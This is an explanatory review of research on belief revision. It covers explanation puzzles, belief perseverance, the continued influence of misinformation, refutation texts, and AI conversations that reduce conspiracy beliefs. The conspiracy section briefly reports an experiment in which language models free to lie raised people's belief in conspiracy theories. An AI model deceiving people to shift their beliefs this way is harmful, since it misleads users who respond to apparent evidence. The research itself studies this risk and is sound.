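According to the 2024 paper, the 60 participants in the second experiment saw only problems with two rules, but according to the 2025 paper, they saw all nine problems. Either the researchers collected the answers about single rules separately, or one of the descriptions is wrong. Either way, the two papers together contain three experiments, not five.

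The papers also describe different scoring rules for these identical counts. In 2024, Vasileiou and Yeoh defined a minimal revision as one that discards or alters any single statement. A participant who altered only the rule about weight in John's problem made a minimal revision by that definition, but a non-minimal one by the 2025 definition. The counts could match only if nobody altered that rule alone, which is hard to believe because the explanation gave people a reason to do so.

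The result would be much more impressive under the 2024 rule. It would mean that in 91% of answers to problems like John's, people changed at least two statements when one would have been enough. Under the 2025 rule, people may have changed just one statement in most of those answers.

The average number of changes suggests that the 2024 description is not quite right. Vasileiou and Yeoh's table gives 282 non-minimal revisions out of 318 (89%), but elsewhere they report 92%, with an average of 1.88 changes. If 92% of answers had changed two or more statements and the rest had changed one, the average would have been at least 1.92. So some of the answers scored as non-minimal must have changed only one statement, unless the average also includes answers that the researchers could not classify.

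The average of 1.88 changes is also not very large. Someone who changed only the rules that the explanation undermines would make one change when it contradicts one rule and two when it contradicts both, or 1.5 on average. By that standard, participants changed about 0.4 more statements per problem than they needed to.

### Splitting a rule into instances

For the third experiment, Vasileiou and colleagues recruited 60 people and replaced each general rule with four specific ones. The diet problem now concerned two people, David and Emma, and two diets, Mediterranean and keto. Four rules covered weight (for example, "If Mediterranean diet is followed, then Mediterranean diet helps David lose weight"), and four similar rules covered iron. There were also two facts: the Mediterranean diet was followed, and the keto diet was followed.

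Participants then learned that David had not lost weight on the Mediterranean diet and read the same explanation about metabolic imbalances as in the second experiment. They indicated whether they would keep, discard or alter each of the ten statements.

This design makes the third experiment stronger evidence than the other two, because the result does not depend on whether revising a rule is a larger change than revising a fact. The researchers counted the statements each participant changed. Altering only the rule about David's weight on the Mediterranean diet was one change, so it was classed as a minimal revision.

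By the measure used in the earlier scoring, giving up the fact would now be a bigger change than giving up the rule about David's weight. If you decide that nobody followed the Mediterranean diet, you lose your reason to think that Emma lost weight on it and that it gave them both enough iron, whereas you can give up the rule and keep both conclusions.

When the news contradicted one rule, the researchers counted any answer that changed more than one statement as non-minimal. When it contradicted two, they allowed two changes. The two-change limit was generous, since one change would have been enough. For example, if a wooden match produced neither light nor smoke, you can restore consistency by deciding that nobody struck it.

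| Kind of problem | Statements | Changes allowed as minimal | Average changes | Scored as non-minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general rule, split into four | 6 | 1 | 2.14 | 72% |
| Two general rules, one contradicted | 10 | 1 | 2.87 | 65% |
| Two general rules, both contradicted | 10 | 2 | 3.81 | 64% |

Overall, 67% of the classified answers were non-minimal. The averages also show that some people went beyond kernel revision, if we consider only the news. In David's case, the news conflicts with two statements, a rule and a fact. Participants changed 2.87 statements on average, so some must have changed at least three, including at least one that did not conflict with the news. The same holds for the other two kinds of problem, where the news conflicts with two and three statements respectively.

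This is the best evidence in the study that people change more than a contradiction requires. It is unclear whether they also changed more than the explanation required. If David did not lose weight because he has a metabolic imbalance, the keto diet may not work for him either, so there is reason to doubt two rules. If Patrick's hands did not shake during a speech because he has practiced stress management, they may not shake in an interview either, and he may not get butterflies in his stomach on either occasion, so there is reason to doubt four rules.

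| Example | Rules the news contradicts | Rules about the same person that the explanation undermines | Average changes for this kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom gets no energy from orange juice because of a metabolic disorder | 1 | 2 | 2.14 |
| David does not lose weight because of a metabolic imbalance | 1 | 2 | 2.87 |
| Patrick shows no sign of nerves because of stress management | 2 | 4 | 3.81 |

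The averages are much closer to the number of rules the explanation undermines than to the number the news contradicts. They fit the first number only roughly because the explanations differ in scope. A wet wooden match gives no reason to doubt that a safety match will light, but neighbours who are away on vacation won't complain about any kind of music or have trouble talking over it. Still, many participants may have worked out what the explanation implied and changed nothing else.

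If so, the experiment supports one part of the explanatory hypothesis, that the explanation determines which beliefs people change. But it would not show that people revise more than they need to, because someone who accepts the explanation has good reason to make all of these changes.

An average can also combine two very different groups of answers. On problems like David's, 35% of answers contained only a single change, the minimum, so the other 65% must have averaged nearly four changes. Four rules were about weight, two for David and two for Emma. Perhaps many participants treated these as instances of one general rule, that diets make people lose weight, and added the same exception to each. They may have done so because the explanation is about people in general, and Emma might have a metabolic imbalance too.

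The researchers count four changes for such a participant. In the second experiment, the same person with the same thought would have altered one general rule, which counts as one change. The measured size of a revision therefore depends on how finely the researchers divide up the beliefs. And if the participant only added "unless she has a metabolic imbalance" to the rules about Emma, they would still expect her to lose weight, because nothing suggests that she has one.

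Other participants may have changed the rules about iron or the fact about the keto diet, which neither the news nor the explanation gives much reason to doubt. Those changes would be real evidence against minimal revision. Vasileiou and colleagues report how many statements people discarded and altered in each problem, but these totals don't distinguish changes to David's keto rule from changes to statements about Emma's iron. At the end, they asked participants whether they had considered how the explanation might apply to other beliefs. The answers help show whether people were extending the explanation, but not which statements they changed.

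Careless answers would also look non-minimal. Someone who tossed a coin to decide whether to keep or change each statement would change more than one of them 89% of the time with six statements and 99% of the time with ten. Participants clearly did better than that, but with so many similar sentences to judge, even a few slips would raise the averages. Slips could not lower the averages in the same way, because the researchers excluded answers that made no changes.

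An explanation with a narrower scope would have been a better test of whether people revise minimally. For example, participants could have been told that David did not lose weight on the Mediterranean diet because he ate a second dinner every night that month, and only that month. This gives no reason to doubt that the keto diet works for him or that either diet works for Emma. If people still changed those rules, they would be revising more than the news and the explanation together require.

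### The missing comparison group

Participants in Vasileiou and colleagues' first experiment had to produce an explanation, and those in the other two received one. The researchers describe no group that revised its beliefs without an explanation, so the study can show how people revise their beliefs when they have one, but not whether they would revise them differently without it.

Earlier experiments do not give a clear baseline for how often people revise the rule without an explanation. Elio and Pelletier gave students everyday problems without an explanation, and the students rejected the rule in 82% of their choices, close to the 86% in Vasileiou and colleagues' second experiment. But when Politzer and Carles used highly plausible rules, students questioned the rule in only 44% of answers. Vasileiou and colleagues say they chose rules of similar plausibility. The explanations either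 nearly doubled the rate of revising the rule or made almost no difference, depending on which study we take as the baseline.

The significance tests do not make this comparison either. The reported p-values are very small (6.52 × 10⁻⁵⁵ for the second experiment as a whole), but in the first two experiments they match a test of whether the classified answers split evenly between minimal and non-minimal. They also treat all the answers as independent, although each person gave up to nine. With a split of 86% to 14%, a test that accounted for this would almost certainly still rule out an even split. But nobody claims that people revise the rule exactly half the time, so ruling this out provides little evidence about minimalism and none about the effect of explanations.

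The p-values reported for the third experiment do not follow from the published counts. For problems with one general rule, 113 answers were non-minimal and 44 were minimal. Testing those counts would give a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁸, not the reported 2.68 × 10⁻²⁴. The researchers may have tested whether people made more changes than the minimum. For problems that require one change, such a test would almost certainly find that they did, because every classified answer contained at least one change, and any answer with two or more would count towards the result.

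The statistics in the 2024 paper are also unreliable. From the same counts of 132 and 29 explanations for problems with one rule, Vasileiou and Yeoh give a p-value of 2.95 × 10⁻⁶, while the 2025 paper gives 4.76 × 10⁻¹⁶. The 2024 paper also reports an effect size of 40 for the whole first experiment, on a scale where researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. The percentages are a better guide to what participants did.

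A suitable comparison would randomly assign people to read David's problem with or without the explanation and ask both groups about the same ten statements. If the group with the explanation changed more rules about David's weight than the other group but the same number of rules about iron, the explanation would have led people to revise more of the relevant beliefs without making them careless about the others. Explanations could also make revisions smaller by giving people a specific exception to add instead of discarding a whole rule. Walsh and Johnson-Laird's comparison slightly supports this, since students who had written an explanation denied the related belief less often than students who had not.

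## Experiments in which people keep beliefs whose support has been withdrawn

Vasileiou and colleagues found that participants often changed more statements than the new information contradicted. Social psychologists have found what looks like the opposite in experiments on belief perseverance, where people keep believing something after learning that the evidence for it was worthless.

In the puzzles, participants learn that something they believed is false, whereas in most perseverance experiments they learn only that they had no good reason to believe it. Suppose Anna believes the diet works because she read about a clinical trial, and then finds out that a journalist made the trial up. The diet may still work, so she can keep her belief without contradicting herself. Under the coherence theory, she can keep it. Under the foundations theory, she can keep it only if she has another reason,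 and under Bayes' rule she should return to the confidence she had before reading about the trial. If she keeps the belief, she revises as a strict minimalist would, but too little by the standards of the foundations theory and Bayes' rule.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard ran two experiments, with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates, in which participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers gave participants false feedback that they had succeeded or failed, then revealed that the feedback had been assigned at random in advance. Participants told they had succeeded still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those told they had failed. In the second experiment, observers who watched the feedback and the debriefing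 also kept their first impressions of the participant.

Participants' mistaken impressions of themselves generally disappeared when Ross and colleagues explained perseverance to them during the debriefing. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) describe early studies in which standard debriefings did not completely undo the effects of several kinds of manipulation, and newer studies in which debriefings did better by explaining how the false feedback worked. Miketta (2018) found that some effects of false feedback lasted a day or more after the debriefing.

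People might cling to opinions about their own ability for emotional reasons. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, therefore chose a question few students care about, whether people who like taking risks make better firefighters. In their first experiment, with 70 Stanford undergraduates, students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and saw how each had chosen between a risky and a cautious option in five dilemmas. In half the booklets the successful firefighter chose the risky options, and in the other half the unsuccessful one did. The students then wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found.

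Two thirds of these students then learned that the researchers had made up the evidence, had assigned them to one version at random, and did not know the true relationship. Finally, all the students gave their own opinions, including estimates of how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would take the risky option in five new dilemmas. The table shows the estimate for successful firefighters minus the estimate for unsuccessful ones, in percentage points, so a positive number means the student associates risk-taking with success. It also includes the second experiment, in which only some students wrote an explanation.

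| | Read that risk-takers succeed | Read that cautious people succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp. 1, explained, no debriefing | 41.8 | −10.9 | 52.7 |
| Exp. 1, explained, debriefing | 31.7 | −5.5 | 37.2 |
| Exp. 2, no explanation, no debriefing | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Exp. 2, explained, debriefing | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Exp. 2, no explanation, debriefing | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

If the debriefing had worked completely, the gap would have been zero. In the first experiment, 71% of the gap remained, and the drop was not significant. In the second, 45% remained among students who had not written an explanation and 84% among those who had. When students predicted the success of four new trainees, 15% of the gap remained without an explanation and 73% with one, an even larger difference.

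The second experiment had only ten students in each group. It also had no group that explained the relationship without being debriefed, so writing an explanation might have strengthened the belief at the start instead of protecting it later. The first experiment did have a group that explained without being debriefed, and its gap (52.7) was smaller than the gap among students in the second experiment who neither explained nor were debriefed (80.6). This comparison between experiments gives no evidence that explaining strengthened the original belief.

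The content of the explanations may matter too. Some students in the first experiment gave a general cause, for instance that firefighters have to brave danger to save people from burning buildings. Others only restated how the two cases differed. The belief survived the debriefing better among students who gave a general cause. The second experiment found a similar tendency, but it was not statistically significant.

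These students may have been reasonable to keep their belief. The debriefing discredited two case studies, but not the idea that rescuing people takes courage, which is a separate reason for the belief. Anderson and colleagues accept that someone who has thought of a real cause, or remembered other evidence, may be right to keep part of the belief. But they point out that the same procedure led students just as easily to opposite beliefs. Those beliefs cannot both be true, so at least one group ended up further from the truth. The result also suggests that the students' mistake was to look for reasons on only one side. Once they had found some, their belief no longer depended on the case studies.

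### Whether people keep track of their reasons

In the 1986 book *Change in View*, Harman used the debriefing studies to argue against the foundations theory. In his example, Karen receives aptitude scores that are high for music and low for history, and concludes that the history course she did well in must have been easy. Some days later she learns that the scores belonged to someone else. Under the foundations theory she should now withdraw her opinion of the course, but to do so she would have to remember that it came from the scores.

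Harman thought that people seldom keep track of the reasons for their beliefs, and took the debriefing studies as evidence. He argued that storing all those reasons would clutter their minds, and that if rationality required it, nearly everyone would be irrational about nearly everything. He proposed a weaker requirement, that people should give up a belief when they positively think their reasons for it were bad, but may keep it when they have simply forgotten them. Gärdenfors later used the same argument to defend the coherence theory. That theory suits AGM, in which a set of beliefs includes no record of which belief supports which.

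However, the students in the firefighter experiments had not forgotten anything. They had read the case studies shortly before, and in interviews afterwards they could all describe the debriefing accurately, and none of them doubted it. They said that the relationship seemed right to them and that the two cases had little to do with what they believed. One student who had read that risk-takers succeed warned the researchers that the study would fail because nobody would believe the opposite.

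Harman could say that these students still failed to track their reasons, since they did not realize how much the case studies had influenced them. But the worry about cluttering memory does not explain this failure, because a booklet is easy to remember for a few minutes. Harman's weaker requirement fits better with the finding that explaining perseverance to participants works. Most people who come to see that their impression arose from random feedback, and so positively believe that their reason was bad, give the impression up.

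In the puzzles, by contrast, people usually stopped believing a conclusion once it lost its support, as with Carol's morning swim and John's iron. The only support in each problem was a sentence they had just read. People can evidently keep track of what a conclusion depends on when the support is in front of them. Harman's argument is about opinions that a person formed long ago, in a way they no longer remember. Neither the puzzles nor the firefighter experiments tested such opinions.

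### The warehouse fire

Misinformation often affects people's reasoning even after they learn that it was wrong. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Most experiments on it are based on a story about a fire in a stationery warehouse, which Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert adapted from a 1988 study by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow.

In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993), University of Michigan students read the story of a fire as a series of short messages. A fire captain suggests that a short circuit in a closet started the fire. A police investigator reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. Firefighters describe oily smoke and explosions, and two of them go to hospital after breathing toxic fumes. Then the investigator sends a second message saying that the closet was empty. After ten minutes on another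 task, the students answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions, and the researchers counted the answers that relied on the paint and gas.

In the first experiment, with 61 students, those who read the correction gave an average of 3.4 such answers, hardly fewer than the 3.9 given by those who did not. A third group, who read that the closet was empty and that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders, gave only 1.1, although 80% of them could recall what the shop sold. The misinformation therefore had its effect when the story made paint and gas a possible cause of the fire, not simply because students had read about them.

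The second experiment, with 81 students, tested whether another cause could replace the withdrawn one. For some students, the messages after the correction mentioned gasoline-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums, which suggested arson. The table shows the average number of answers of each kind.

| What the students read | Relied on paint and gas | Relied on arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
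| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Closet empty from the start, signs of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The correction alone made almost no difference, although 95% of the students who read it recalled it. When students also read about signs of arson, they explained the fire almost as if they had never read about the paint. But they still mentioned the paint or gas an average of 3.25 times without adding that it was not there, compared with 0.29 times in the group that had never read about it.

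The counts may exaggerate what students believed. In the first experiment, when Johnson and Seifert asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all the students, including those who had read no correction, named the paint and gas. The counts also included any mention of carelessness, and any mention of the closet that did not say it was empty. But a student who answered that the fire began in the closet was only repeating the fire captain's theory, which nobody had withdrawn.

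Johnson and Seifert argue that people fall back on a discredited cause because their account of the event is incomplete without it. If there was no paint, the oily smoke and the explosions have no explanation, and arson supplies one. But the smoke and the explosions are also evidence that something like paint and gas was in the building, and the second police message rules out only the closet. Gasoline-soaked rags are evidence too, and if they explain the smoke, there is less reason to suspect paint. A careful investigator might therefore give the same pattern of answers as someone who merely wants a complete story.

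The control groups read about the same smoke and explosions but didn't think of paint, so the misinformation made a difference. It didn't necessarily lead to a mistake, however. It may have suggested a hypothesis that the other clues still supported, much as the invented case studies made students think of reasons why brave firefighters succeed.

These experiments also bear on whether people lose track of their reasons. In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert describe an earlier view that people draw inferences from misinformation before it is corrected and then cannot find and undo them all. If so, an immediate correction should work better than a late one, because it leaves less time to draw inferences. But in Johnson and Seifert's 1994 article, the best known on the effect, readers relied on the misinformation equally often whether the correction came immediately or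 later. The readers seem to have drawn at least some of their inferences after learning that the claim was false.

### How much a correction leaves behind

Almost thirty years later, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, repeated that article's first experiment online in French. They asked 44 people six questions about the fire and had them divide ten points among four possible answers to each, according to how plausible the answers were. People who had read about the paint and gas and then a correction gave an average of 21.7 of the 60 points to answers based on the paint and gas. People who had read from the start that the closet was empty gave those answers 15.8, close to the 15 that an even split would give. The difference was significant (p = .028), but at 0.69 standard deviations it was less than half the original effect of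 1.52. With so few people, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3.

Laurent and colleagues also discuss two online experiments from 2019 by Connor Desai and Reimers. The control group read the correction without having read the misinformation. The correction said that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. This group referred to the paint and gas as often as people who had first read the claim as fact. The correction may have worked for everybody, or it may have given the control group the idea of paint. In the second case, the effect does not require anyone to have believed the misinformation, and calling it a failure to give up a belief is misleading.

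*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that people who received a detailed description of the continued influence effect before reading the story relied less on the outdated information, but did not stop relying on it.

Researchers disagree about how well corrections work. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Chan and Albarracin pooled 75 studies of misinformation about science and found that corrections had an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute this finding in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, argues that nobody should take such averages at face value, partly because meta-analyses nearly always include badly designed studies. In their reply to Butler and colleagues, Chan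 and Albarracin (2025) restate their finding and explain that they combined studies of belief updating, belief perseverance, debunking, correction and continued influence.

Averages over such different studies are hard to interpret because whether a correction appears to work depends on the comparison group. Among students in the second firefighter experiment who had not written an explanation, the debriefing removed 55% of the gap. A researcher who compared these students with others who had no debriefing would conclude that corrections work, but one who compared them with people who had never seen the case studies would conclude that corrections fail. Laurent and colleagues cite one meta-analysis that found corrections moderately reduce belief in misinformation, and another that found a generally small influence remains.

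In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) suggest that some of that remainder comes from conclusions people draw spontaneously from the misinformation, such as what sort of person it describes. Suppose you read that a mayor took a bribe and decide that she is dishonest. When you learn that there was no bribe, you may stop believing she took one but still think she is dishonest. That related belief has then survived the loss of its support, the reverse of what happened to John's iron.

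Alternative explanations also seem to weaken beliefs people hold outside the laboratory. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, reports on a meta-analysis in which fact-checking and alternative explanations both modestly reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

### Corrections with and without an explanation

Educational psychologists study refutation texts, which state a common misconception, say that it is false, and explain why. A typical one says that many people think the color red enrages bulls, but that this is wrong because bulls cannot see red and charge when they feel threatened by the matador.

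Rich, Van Loon and colleagues tested what the explanation adds in *Belief in Corrective Feedback for Common Misconceptions* (2017). Students judged 30 statements true or false, most of them based on common misconceptions. A computer then showed them which answers were wrong. Some students saw only this refutation, while others also read an explanation of up to three sentences for each mistake. Students rated how much they believed each correction, from 0 to 100, and retook the test a week later. The first experiment had 62 participants. The second had 48, who rated the correction before they saw any explanation. The table covers only the statements that students got wrong on the first test.

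| | Refutation only | Refutation and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Exp. 1, belief in the correction | 49 | 68 |
| Exp. 1, correct a week later | 43% | 74% |
| Exp. 2, belief in the correction, before any explanation | 48 | 52 |
| Exp. 2, correct a week later | 40% | 62% |

Students who saw only the refutation went back to their original mistake more than half the time. They did not much believe the correction, and the less they believed it, the less likely they were to answer correctly a week later. In the second experiment, this relationship disappeared among students who then read an explanation. The explanation helped most with the corrections students had found hardest to believe.

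Explanations also made students' confidence in their mistakes matter less. In the first experiment, students who saw only the refutation corrected 54% of the mistakes they had been least confident about and 31% of those they had been most confident about, as Gärdenfors would expect if confidence reflects entrenchment. With an explanation, the figures were 75% and 71%.

Rich and colleagues conclude that explanations work partly by making a correction more believable, but in the second experiment, students who believed an explanation more strongly were not significantly more likely to answer correctly later (p = .10). Explanations may also work by making the answer easier to remember. A week later, it is probably easier to recall that bulls cannot see red than that statement 17 was false. A third group that read an equally memorable fact about bulls, unrelated to why they charge, would have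 helped separate the two possibilities.

Some evidence suggests that the causal content matters. Van Boekel, Lassonde and colleagues (2016), in *Source credibility and the processing of refutation texts*, describe earlier work by Kendeou and colleagues in which new information suppressed a misconception best when it explained a cause. In their own experiments, refutations with explanations worked equally well whether they came from a credible source, such as a professor, or a less credible one, such as a celebrity. The source made a difference only when the researchers told readers to pay attention to it. Readers thus seem to accept a good explanation, whether true or false, without asking who gave it.

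### What the explanation explains

Explanations protected the belief in the firefighter experiments and displaced it in the warehouse and misconception experiments. In the firefighter experiments, students came up with their own explanations of why risk-takers would succeed, which supported the belief that the researchers later undermined. In the other experiments, the researchers supplied explanations that supported the correction, such as arson and the eyesight of bulls. Because the explanations differed in both source and content, this comparison doesn't show that people defend their own explanations and yield to those of others.

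The puzzles suggest that this difference in content matters more. Participants in Vasileiou and colleagues' first experiment wrote their own explanations, which usually undermined the rule because the researchers had asked them to explain why it had failed. An explanation gives people a reason to keep a belief if it explains why the belief is true, and a reason to give it up if it explains why the belief is false or how the facts could be as they are without it.

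None of these experiments varied the source and the content of the explanation separately. Researchers could give some students a ready-made account of why risk-takers make good firefighters, and ask readers of the warehouse story to come up with their own explanations for the oily smoke. If the content matters and the source does not, the students should keep their belief after a debriefing, and the readers should stop attributing the smoke to paint.

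The tasks also differ in whether participants had to accept the contradicting information. Participants in the puzzles did, but Rich and colleagues' students could reject the correction, and on average they rated their belief in a bare refutation at about the middle of the scale. Readers of the warehouse story received two conflicting messages from the same investigator and were not told which to trust. Someone who only partly believes a correction has reason not to revise fully, and a researcher who assumes full acceptance could mistake this for stubbornness.

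Doubt about the correction cannot fully explain why people keep these beliefs. The students in the firefighter experiment said they accepted the debriefing, and in later experiments retracted information continued to influence readers even when they rated the retraction as highly credible. But such doubt does mean that the same people, reasoning in the same way, can make small revisions in these experiments and large ones in the puzzles.

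## Studies of whether explanations change related beliefs outside the puzzles

In the puzzles, people often gave up related beliefs along with the one that the new information contradicted. But those beliefs came from statements they had just read and had no stake in. Other researchers have tested whether changes spread among beliefs that people already held or had learned from evidence.

Suppose Anna has long believed a health writer's advice about diets and sleep. She learns that he was wrong about diets, and becomes less sure of his advice about sleep. This could be sound inference, because she relied on the same writer for both. It could be a general loss of confidence, in which one mistake makes her less sure of everything, including things she never learned from him. Or it could come from a drive for coherence, if she finds it uncomfortable to trust him on one subject and not on another.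 She doubts the sleep advice in all three cases, so researchers can only distinguish them by looking at which other beliefs change, and when.

### Conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the theory with the model, which had their stated reasons and instructions to change their minds. A control group talked to the model about the American medical system, cats and dogs, or firefighters. The conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

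In the first experiment, participants also rated 15 other well-known theories before and after the conversation. The table shows the average change in points, leaving out the discussed theory if it was one of the 15.

| | Discussed their theory | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other theories, immediately afterwards | −3.1 | +1.6 | −4.7 |
| Other theories, two months later | −2.5 | – | – |
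| Other theories they had believed, immediately afterwards | −9.4 | −3.3 | −6.1 |
| Other theories they had believed, two months later | – | – | −5.3 |

Belief in the discussed theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group and had not recovered two months later. The effect on other theories that people had believed was a little over a third as large. Persuasion probably didn't cause the control group's drop of 3.3 points. When a person's high ratings are selected, some will have been high by chance, and those tend to be lower the second time.

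Someone who stops believing that the 2020 election was stolen can consistently go on believing that British government agencies help distribute illegal drugs, so a strict minimalist would expect the second belief to stay the same. But both theories may rest partly on a shared assumption, such as that officials can keep large secrets. If the conversation undermines that assumption, a sound reasoner will doubt both theories.

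The questionnaire also included three real conspiracies, one of them the tobacco industry's. These could help show whether people had become less sure of everything or had learned something about bad evidence. The test would be imperfect because someone who has become skeptical of conspiracies in general has some reason to doubt a real one they know little about. When participants chose to discuss a real conspiracy (1.2% did), the conversation did not significantly change their belief in it.

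In 2026 *Science* warned readers about problems with the study's data. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected data, which Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, cover 2,044 people with complete ratings, compared with 2,190 in the original article. The revised abstract still reports that belief in the discussed theory fell by about 20% and that belief in unrelated theories also fell. The figures in the table come from the original analysis. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

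### Facts and explanations in the conversations

The model gave people evidence, alternative explanations and encouragement to think critically all at once, so any of these could have caused the change in related beliefs. Later experiments separate the effects of some of them, but mainly on belief in the theory under discussion, not on related beliefs.

*Just the facts* describes an experiment in which 1,297 people each had one of several versions of the conversation. Belief still fell when the model gave factual information without otherwise trying to persuade, when it kept its answers short, and when participants knew its purpose was to change their minds. The effect disappeared only when the model tried to persuade people without counterevidence.

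People evidently need facts to change their minds, but explanations may still contribute, because a fact that counts against a conspiracy theory is often also an explanation. For example, someone might think the moon landings were faked because the American flag seems to wave in the photographs. Learning that a horizontal rod held the flag out would give them both a fact and an explanation. A model restricted to facts will therefore still explain a good deal, while one that has to avoid counterevidence can offer few explanations.

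A conversation seems to reduce belief in conspiracy theories more than a list of facts does. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Those who discussed their theory about the attempt with a language model ended up believing it 0.38 standard deviations less than control participants, who read a fact sheet or discussed something irrelevant. But a conversation can address each person's own reasons, so it may simply have supplied more relevant facts.

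Deference to a machine does not explain the effect. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a preregistered test of this with 955 people. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that belief fell in that test whether people thought the source was an AI or a human.

False claims can change beliefs too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models that were free to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. People seem to respond to whatever looks like good evidence, so even someone who reasons soundly could accept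 a false claim and then revise related beliefs to fit it.

One other study, ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, measured a change beyond the beliefs under discussion. It reports that fact-based conversations lowered belief in the conspiracy theories and also made participants more favorable toward Jews. If someone disliked Jews partly because of the theory, the dislike lost some of its support, as the last belief does in the chain puzzles.

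### Reports about vaccines

People can also revise related beliefs when they receive statistics without an explanation. Lin and Tung (2026), in *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update*, ran an experiment on Covid-19 vaccines in Taiwan in November 2021. Participants estimated how effective each of five vaccines was and how well it prevented hospitalization, then ranked the vaccines by how much they wanted to read about them. The researchers showed most participants trial results for up to three vaccines, chosen sometimes based on their preferences and sometimes at random. Participants then estimated the figures for all five vaccines again. The main analysis includes 632 people.

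On average, the trial results exceeded people's expectations by 13 points for efficacy and 25 points for preventing hospitalization. The table shows how many percentage points beliefs about one vaccine moved for every 10 points by which a report exceeded expectations.

| Source of the surprise | Efficacy | Preventing hospitalization |
|---|---|---|
| The vaccine's own report | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Reports on other vaccines, when people had not read this one's | 1.3 | 3.7 |
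| Reports on other vaccines, when people had also read this one's | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The figures in the last row do not differ significantly from zero. Reports on other vaccines therefore changed people's beliefs about a vaccine at least half as much as its own report did, but only when people had not seen its own report.

This pattern fits sound inference. If you know nothing specific about Moderna's vaccine, good results for Pfizer's are some evidence about it, since both use the same technology. Once you have read Moderna's own results, Pfizer's add little. A general rise in optimism would not account for this pattern, because it would not disappear when people read Moderna's results. No one explained why the vaccines should resemble each other, so people can extend a change in one belief to related ones without being given an explanation.

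But Lin and Tung average the surprise over all the other vaccines, so their analysis doesn't show whether news about Pfizer affected beliefs about Moderna more than beliefs about AstraZeneca, which uses a different technology. People who reason soundly would change their beliefs about Moderna more.

People also raised their efficacy estimates for vaccines they had asked to read about but received no report on. The increase was 5.8 points larger than for vaccines outside their top three, after the researchers controlled for initial estimates and for reports on other vaccines. The difference might reflect wishful thinking or imprecise initial estimates. Someone who chooses to read about a vaccine probably thinks better of it than a single hasty estimate shows, and a second estimate will tend to correct that.

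Participants gave both sets of estimates in one session, with a median length of 15 minutes, so the experiment does not show how long the spread lasted.

### Explaining without new information

Other researchers kept the information the same and varied whether people had to explain something. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people. Participants rated how well they understood six things on a scale from 1 to 7, tried to explain one of them in as much detail as possible, and then rated all six again.

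In the first two experiments, all six items were devices, such as zippers and helicopters. After trying to explain one device, people rated their understanding of the others lower too. In the third experiment, the six items also included how snow forms, how earthquakes occur and how trade with China affects Americans. Participants' ratings still fell for items they had not explained, even when those were unrelated to what they had explained.

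The effect was small. In the second and third experiments, a control group copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything, and their ratings still fell by about 0.1 standard deviations. In the second experiment, that was half the drop among people who explained something. Much of the apparent effect in the first experiment, which had no control group, may therefore come from rating the same things twice.

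Some of this apparent general loss of confidence could be sound inference. If you discover that you can't explain a zipper, you learn that you overestimated your understanding of it, and you may well have overestimated your understanding of snow too. But in the third experiment, people who explained speedometers or snow felt afterwards that they understood that topic better, and still lowered their ratings of how well they understood the others. Meyers and colleagues also describe unpublished work by Roeder and Nelson in which explaining how to boil an egg, which most people can do, had a similar effect. Perhaps explaining anything in detail makes people adopt a stricter standard for understanding. Meyers and colleagues tried to prevent this in the later experiments by defining understanding as the ability to give a full causal explanation, but ratings still fell.

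These participants changed their opinion of themselves. Someone who becomes less sure that they understand snow need not give up any belief about how it forms. People in the conspiracy study might likewise have doubted other theories simply because they had struggled to defend one. Describing their theory and evidence cannot account for the difference between the two groups, because both did so before the researchers assigned them to a conversation, but arguing with the model afterwards might have added to the effect. Meyers and colleagues expect the loss of confidence to be brief, though they did not measure how long it lasts, whereas the doubts about other conspiracy theories lasted two months.

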